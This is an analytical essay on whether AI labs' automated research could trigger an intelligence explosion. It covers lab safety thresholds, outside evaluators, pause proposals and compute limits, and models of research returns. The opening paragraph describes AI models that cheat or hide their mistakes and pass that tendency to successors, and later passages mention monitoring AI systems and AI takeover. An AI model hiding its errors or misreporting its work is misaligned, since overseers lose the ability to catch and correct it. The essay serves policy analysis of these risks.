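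Some mistakes wouldn't show up as failed experiments. If a model with a slight tendency to cheat or hide its mistakes helps train and review the next model, it could pass that tendency on, and the tendency could become harder to notice. Anthropic warns that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. A lab that had removed its human reviewers to keep up with a rival would have fewer people to get through 424 hours of reading a week and recognise the problem.

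## Can safety rules and governments slow the process?

Some limits are frictions, which hold a lab back only until it finds a way around them. Slow experiments and scarce data are examples, as is slow review of agents' work, which a lab will try to fix by training better reviewers or reviewing less. A brake is a limit that someone imposes on purpose, on a lab that could otherwise go faster. If people approve each large training run only because the automated reviewer isn't good enough yet, their approval is friction, and the lab will drop it when the reviewer improves. The same approval is a brake if the lab would keep it even with a better reviewer.

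Better agents tend to remove practical obstacles that slow research. They also make a deliberate slowdown harder to maintain, because the lab gives up more by waiting. By December 2026, labs and politicians had written many rules and proposals about self-improvement, but hardly any would require a lab to slow down.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It includes a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would reach if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI made progress twice as fast.

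For the doubling to count, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest rate the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, as opposed to more staff or chips. Finally, the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even further.

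Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, a gain that used to take three years.

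Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to define. The July wording excludes a case where progress would be several times slower without agents, but the overall pace has stayed the same because ideas have become harder to find as quickly as agents have improved. Excluding this case makes sense if the threshold is meant to warn of an intelligence explosion, but less sense if it is meant to warn that people are losing track of the research, since agents would still be doing most of the work.

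### What follows when Anthropic reaches it

Anthropic's plans at the threshold are mostly about security and oversight. It would fund ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test Claude's alignment systematically, and to attack its own safeguards and find more weaknesses than its outside bug hunters do. At least one outside expert would review its reports on this work.

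None of these plans requires slower research. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't steal its models and do great harm with them, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

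Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but it hasn't yet shown that its own is safe. In the second, every competitor that will soon have a comparable model can make strong arguments for safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when a delay would be most useful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

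Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, have to approve a risk report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers already impose. The Trust can also demand an outside review, but had not done so by the August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

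### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In August Anthropic addressed that possibility and said publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold.

The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

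METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. By November, Cotra had read METR's wider assessment and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

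The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's own benchmark analysis gives values from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, so whoever applies the threshold has to use judgement. The condition about causes is easier to satisfy, because even Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's contribution, 44%, would probably count as substantial.

Anthropic then changed its position across three versions of the documents for its planned share sale, which Zinner compared. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

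The day before the last filing, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it didn't think had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count expected progress. This is sensible, since benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. But in the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it saw.

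How Anthropic met the threshold may also affect its duties. Its rules require outside review of a heavily redacted report when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross it, this requirement may not apply yet, although METR has been reviewing the reports anyway.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading labs set similar thresholds, OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

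| Lab | Threshold | What the lab says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI, or models that can replace all researchers | More security, monitoring and outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | The equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
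| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with a higher level of security |

OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closest to a real brake, but it applies only after roughly a fivefold speed-up. A lab progressing twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's. Google's acceleration threshold gives no number, so careful readers could disagree about whether a twofold speed-up was "substantial". OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. All three companies can rewrite their thresholds, as Anthropic has done twice this year.

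### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders have gained much better access in the past few months. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report. They saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. For the assessment of acceleration, METR also had access to internal data and staff.

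In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these groups to delay publication.

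Redaction is still a serious limit. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that it made METR's work on acceleration harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the same model, along with the inspectors at American nuclear plants. But both work for agencies that can order a bank or a power plant to stop what it is doing, while a lab can carry on even if METR publishes a warning.

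### What governments can require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, so the auditors may start before the standards are ready.

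Three proposals in Congress go further. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, as Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

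Requiring approval before release does little to slow self-improvement, because a lab can use a model for research without releasing it. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was withholding a model apparently stronger than Mythos, but wasn't slowing development broadly.

A limit on how fast capabilities grow would address internal research directly, but the regulator would have to measure that growth. Even with unusual access, METR got estimates that differed by a factor of more than two. The company's clearest tests no longer register improvement, according to The Next Web. A lab close to the limit would also have a reason to choose tests that made its progress look slow.

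Timing is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it this month, they would start in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would by then have made as much progress as used to take three years.

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Could it make a lab slow down? |
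|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Voluntary | Only OpenAI's "Critical" level clearly would |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreements with the labs | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Not directly |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Proposals | Yes, by blocking dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, including by limiting capability growth |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the developers write it themselves. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting requirements either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. They want labs to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and research agents. These figures would help settle the argument over what caused Anthropic's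 acceleration.

For now, securities law may inform the public more than AI law does. A company selling shares is liable for misleading investors about important risks, and Zinner found no announcement outside the share-offering documents that Anthropic had met its threshold.

### The case for slowing down together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Brinsa reports that his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic's research institute had already argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. The institute expects that Anthropic would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

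Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, warn that the pace of an intelligence explosion is itself a danger. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Defences that depend on physical work, legislation or ordinary policymaking would fall behind, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance.

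The usual objection to a pause by one lab is that rivals would catch up. If a lab is six months ahead and stops, a rival moving at the lab's former pace catches up in six months. If both labs double their pace and the gap in progress stays the same, the lead shrinks to three months. A careful leader then has less time for safety just when it needs more. Anthropic accepts that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab was in front.

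There are also commercial reasons to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October share-offering document as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow the frontier by itself. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion. Commitments that large would make a long pause very expensive, even if all its rivals paused as well.

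A joint pause would also require the labs to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and each lab would have to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose hardware. Countries have built verification systems for other technologies, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but these took decades to develop.

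Self-improvement may be even harder to verify than a large training run because it can consist of thousands of small experiments. An inspector outside a busy data centre can't tell whether its chips are serving customers or testing a new algorithm. Outsiders who watch only product launches will miss models that a lab uses internally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

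These objections are strongest against a complete, worldwide halt agreed at short notice and weaker against preparing for one, because slow verification is a reason to start early. Chan and colleagues suggest developing ways to verify compliance and to pause particular workloads with the help of data centre operators. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

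### Limiting compute for experiments

Chips are easier to count than ideas, so a government that wanted to slow research could limit the compute available for experiments. How well this would work depends on σ, the measure of how easily labour can replace compute. The production function used earlier gives the amount of experiment compute that would keep research at today's pace after research labour had grown. With α = 0.5, the results are as follows:

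| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% of today's compute | 50% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 0.5, halving experiment compute would cancel the effect of almost any number of additional agents. If σ is 1, the government would have to take away 99% of the compute to cancel a hundredfold increase in labour. Limiting compute therefore works best when scarce compute would have slowed research anyway, and worst when a software-only explosion is most likely.

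A fixed limit on compute would also become less effective as AI agents got better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, the compute that leading models saved by choosing better experiments was doubling every three months. If the same happened at a lab, three months' improvement would make up for losing half its experiment compute. The government would have to keep tightening the limit, and would need to know how fast the agents were improving.

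Limiting only the size of the largest training run could backfire. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute for its largest model. If the government halved the maximum training run and left research compute alone, the lab could run twice as many of these experiments, and more if it moved the spare chips to research. The limit would hold back the next model but might speed up the search for better algorithms, except those that help only at large scale.

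A limit on all of a lab's chips would be easier to check, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what each chip was doing. But the lab would choose what to cut. OpenAI used about 44% of its compute to run models for users in 2025, so it could have lost a quarter of its chips without cutting any experiments, by cutting more than half of that share.

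## Would the speed-up be sudden?

Full automation could give a lab's research a one-time speed-up, because agents would no longer have to wait for people. It could also start a loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner, which an intelligence explosion requires. But the loop could be so weak that research takes years to become dramatically faster.

### The condition for an explosion

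In Forethought's paper on a software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson model the loop as a balance between two forces. Better software lets a lab run more agents, or better ones, on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. The balance depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles:

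A = S^r

Here A is software efficiency and S is all the research done so far, both relative to their starting levels. To double A, the lab has to multiply S by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If agents do all the research and their output rises in proportion to A, the lab also has twice as much research effort for each new doubling. The time a doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

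2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, keeps the same pace when r is 1, and slows when r is below 1. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 each takes 0.89 times as long, and at r = 1.9 each takes 0.72 times as long.

An r above 1 doesn't have to mean a sudden change. The table shows how long software progress would take to become ten times as fast as at the start. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months. The last column assumes that full automation immediately triples that pace, so the first doubling takes two months.

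| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Efficiency gain needed | Time if the first doubling takes 6 months | Time if it takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 100 billion-fold | 7.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 million-fold | 4.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 130-fold | 1.6 years | 6 months |

With a low r, the lab might run out of possible improvements first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after full automation before it reached its limits. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. If r were 1.2 and the limit were at the low end of this range, progress would stop just as it became ten times as fast. In practice, r would fall below 1 before then,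 because the last improvements would presumably be the hardest to find.

### Estimates of r

When software and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. Eth and Davidson collected the rates for software. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation it halved every four to six months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though over a much shorter period. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which puts r above 1. But they also cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the families it examined had barely improved in decades, so an r above 1 can't be assumed for software in general.

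*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as the measure of research input and earlier estimates of efficiency gains as the output. Its central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimate for language models is 1.89, and its interval, from 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1.

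Paper counts are a poor measure of research input. The Transformer uses residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the field being counted, the true r is higher than the estimate. The output data are also poor, since Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field and had to assume it was constant. Most estimates also leave out gains made after pretraining. According to Eth and Davidson, single innovations of that kind have often improved performance on particular tasks as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, so leaving them out probably makes the estimates of r too low.

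Another problem is that economists developed the formula for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, while a lab that had just automated its research would be adding labour hundreds of times faster. The formula also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, and Trammell's model of parallel research was meant to correct this.

Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4, and forecast that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But the calculation also uses an estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call estimates like this unrealistic, because researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. If twice as many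 researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would make each doubling take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

### Labour alone, or labour and compute?

It is also unclear from the published estimates which research inputs r covers. Ho and Whitfill use the number of papers as a proxy for all research input, including both people and experiments. Chan and colleagues interpret r as the return to labour alone, because they want to know what more agents could do with a fixed stock of chips. However, compute grew along with the number of researchers while those papers appeared. The estimated return to labour therefore includes some progress that needed extra chips, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates r for a software-only explosion.

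A second calculation by Ho and Whitfill shows that r depends heavily on whether compute is counted alongside staff. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff alone gives an r of 1.3, enough for an explosion. But compute seems to make up about two-thirds of research spending, and weighting staff and compute by their shares gives an r of about 0.96, slightly too low for one.

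Even that number assumes that labour and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed, only the labour part of research input can grow. In the Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of 0.55, doubling the number of agents multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, not by 2. The length of each doubling then changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 0.55)

and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

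| r | Research effort doubles with software efficiency | Compute fixed, labour exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Of the estimates by Ho and Whitfill, only the one for language models is still high enough, and even then each doubling would take 98% as long as the last, too small a speed-up to notice. Ho and Whitfill themselves are more pessimistic, because they give labour an exponent of a third, which raises the threshold to 3, well above all their central estimates. They took that exponent from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, and then adjusted it for shares given to staff and for employees who don't do research.

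The threshold returns to 1 if Davidson is right that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, because both inputs then double along with efficiency. It stays at 1.8 or higher if a lab needs near-frontier experiments. The data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* fit both views. If r is between 1 and 1.8, a range that includes the estimate for computer vision, the answer depends entirely on how much a lab can learn from small experiments.

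### The last tasks that people do

Labs already use tens of thousands of agents, which makes a sudden increase in the *number* of agents less likely. But this is much weaker evidence that automating the last human work would change little.

Suppose agents are 100 times as fast as people, and a lab hands them another tenth of its work every six months. By Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up as follows:

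| Share of work that agents do | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

With infinitely fast agents, raising the share of work they do from zero to 90% would raise the maximum speed-up from 1 to 10, and going from 90% to 99% would raise it from 10 to 100. A lab could therefore increase that share steadily for years and still see a steep rise in speed at the end. In August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development and did none of it without people, so most of that rise would still be ahead.

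A shortage of chips would make the speed-up more gradual. The last tenth of the work could also take much longer to automate than earlier tenths, since labs presumably automate the easiest tasks first. If going from 90% to 99% automation took five years, the same tenfold gain would average less than 60% a year.

Economists make a related argument, known as the Baumol effect: as automation makes most tasks cheap, total output comes to depend on the few that remain slow and expensive. Many economists have concluded that explosive growth requires automating every task. If they are right, failing to automate even one part of AI research, such as judging which problems matter, would prevent explosive progress.

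Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that it might not be. He replaces the single quantity A with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip gets done on those tasks. People do the rest. If agents were unlimited, the most research the lab could do would be

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. At σ = 0, every task is essential and the formula reduces to Amdahl's ceiling. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling more than 350-fold. In his model the human share never reaches zero. But if it shrinks fast enough, the ceiling keeps moving out of the way and progress can accelerate anyway.

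Efficiency and capability both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans soon limit progress. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no additional agents. Earlier models assumed that enough weak researchers could do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli doubts, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

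To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. He attributed a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more training compute. This gave a return on capability of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion. The return on efficiency was only 1.07, with efficiency doubling about every nine months and the labs' research staff about every ten.

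Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs cover a range of published estimates and the model leaves out experiment compute. Including it could lower the figure a lot. His firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. If his central value of 1.07 is right, an explosion would build up more slowly than the r = 1.1 explosion in the first row of the table.

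I find the result for efficiency easier to trust than the one for capability.

The time-horizon method assumes that a model that can do tasks of a certain length can also do all shorter ones. But some of the hardest decisions in research are quick. A senior researcher may need only ten minutes to see that a project is hopeless, and an agent that can write code for a week may still miss it. If the remaining human work is mostly decisions like that, longer horizons won't remove it at the rate Tadepalli calculates.

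### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues look for signs of acceleration before full automation. They follow the loop through three steps and multiply the results:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute. The return to research is assumed to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. On those figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

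Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output over about the same period, which is 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required about a tenfold increase. The true figure was probably below 9%, since the staff may have exaggerated and labour is only part of research effort. With a labour exponent of 0.55, quadrupling labour raises total research effort by only about 5% per point.

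The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software as a whole became ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop might already have been strong enough. But research inputs have also been growing faster, which lowers the return again by an amount outsiders don't know. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

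The loop is probably getting stronger. Staff informally put their gain at twelvefold by the autumn, up from fourfold in March. If that is accurate, and the models improved by fewer than seven or eight points in between, the gain per point was above 15%. After allowing for labour's share of research, the gain per point would be above 15% only if the models improved by fewer than about four points.

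A loop can also pass the threshold and then fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they make that part 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes less than twice as efficient. The room for improvement can also be small from the start. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

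In both a growth spurt and the start of an explosion, a lab's models would improve faster and its agents would contribute more each month, so researchers couldn't at first tell the two apart from benchmark scores. It would help to know what the agents were improving. Gains concentrated in code that is easy to test would suggest a spurt, while new network designs and training methods would suggest a longer acceleration.

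### How quickly the loop can turn

The doubling formula treats progress as continuous, so that agents improve the moment software does, but real improvements arrive in rounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how much this can change a forecast. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in a year. The continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity after three months, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

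A 1,806-fold increase in a year would still be an explosion by any ordinary standard. But a lab with three-month rounds could examine at least one or two completed generations before the largest changes, whereas under the continuous equation it would have almost no warning.

At r = 1.9, with a first doubling of six months, the formula predicts that efficiency will be doubling every two weeks after eight doublings. A lab that needs three months to train a new model couldn't put all of those gains into its agents that quickly. It could deploy some at once, such as faster code for running models or better scaffolding, and keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, if the lab didn't use the savings to train larger models. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go.

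### What forecasters expect

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled led many forecasters to expect an explosion sooner. The day after the estimate was published, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on her estimate that AI already makes researchers about ten times as productive, and on gains from agents continuing to outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

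The AI Futures Project changed its forecast five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of these forecasters had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

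Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This is a large reversal from February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. The earlier comparison covered a range of predictions, though, while the new one covers how much AI speeds up research. The new forecast also relies heavily on a single assessment of one company.

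Small changes in estimates of uplift can move the forecast date by years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they prefer to forecast when AI will replace human coders by estimating how quickly uplift minus 1 is doubling and extending the trend. Staff reports from Anthropic cover more than coding, but they can illustrate how sensitive this method is. If uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, uplift minus 1 was doubling about every four months, and uplift would reach a hundredfold by the autumn of 2027. If the true figure in October was 6, the doubling time was more than nine months, and uplift would reach a hundredfold in early 2030.

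In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that full automation is closer than he thought, because AI is helping more than he expected and improving faster. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards on fixed compute. It is sensible to separate these conclusions, because if a lab's pace has doubled while its staff and compute grew, that is some evidence of how good its agents are, but much weaker evidence about r.

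Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable doing so and now thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field may require data that no lab has, and people with long timelines usually expect the delay at this step.

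*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people remain sceptical.

Other panels have been much more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025, in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, the median was 8%. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median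 superforecaster said 2047.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation | The acceleration keeps compounding |
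| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate is about right, and labs don't deliberately slow down |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work by about 2050 | It happens this century |
| Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026 | Fast progress in capabilities, slower effects on society | Institutions change more slowly than models |

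These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. A lab could automate its own research in 2027 while AI remained worse than good lawyers and managers for many years, because a lab can test code in minutes but not a legal strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute also polled its panel in April and May, before METR's report. The forecasts disagree most about whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon be superhuman at everything else. Lifland and colleagues think it probably would, but even a very high r for AI research wouldn't prove them right.
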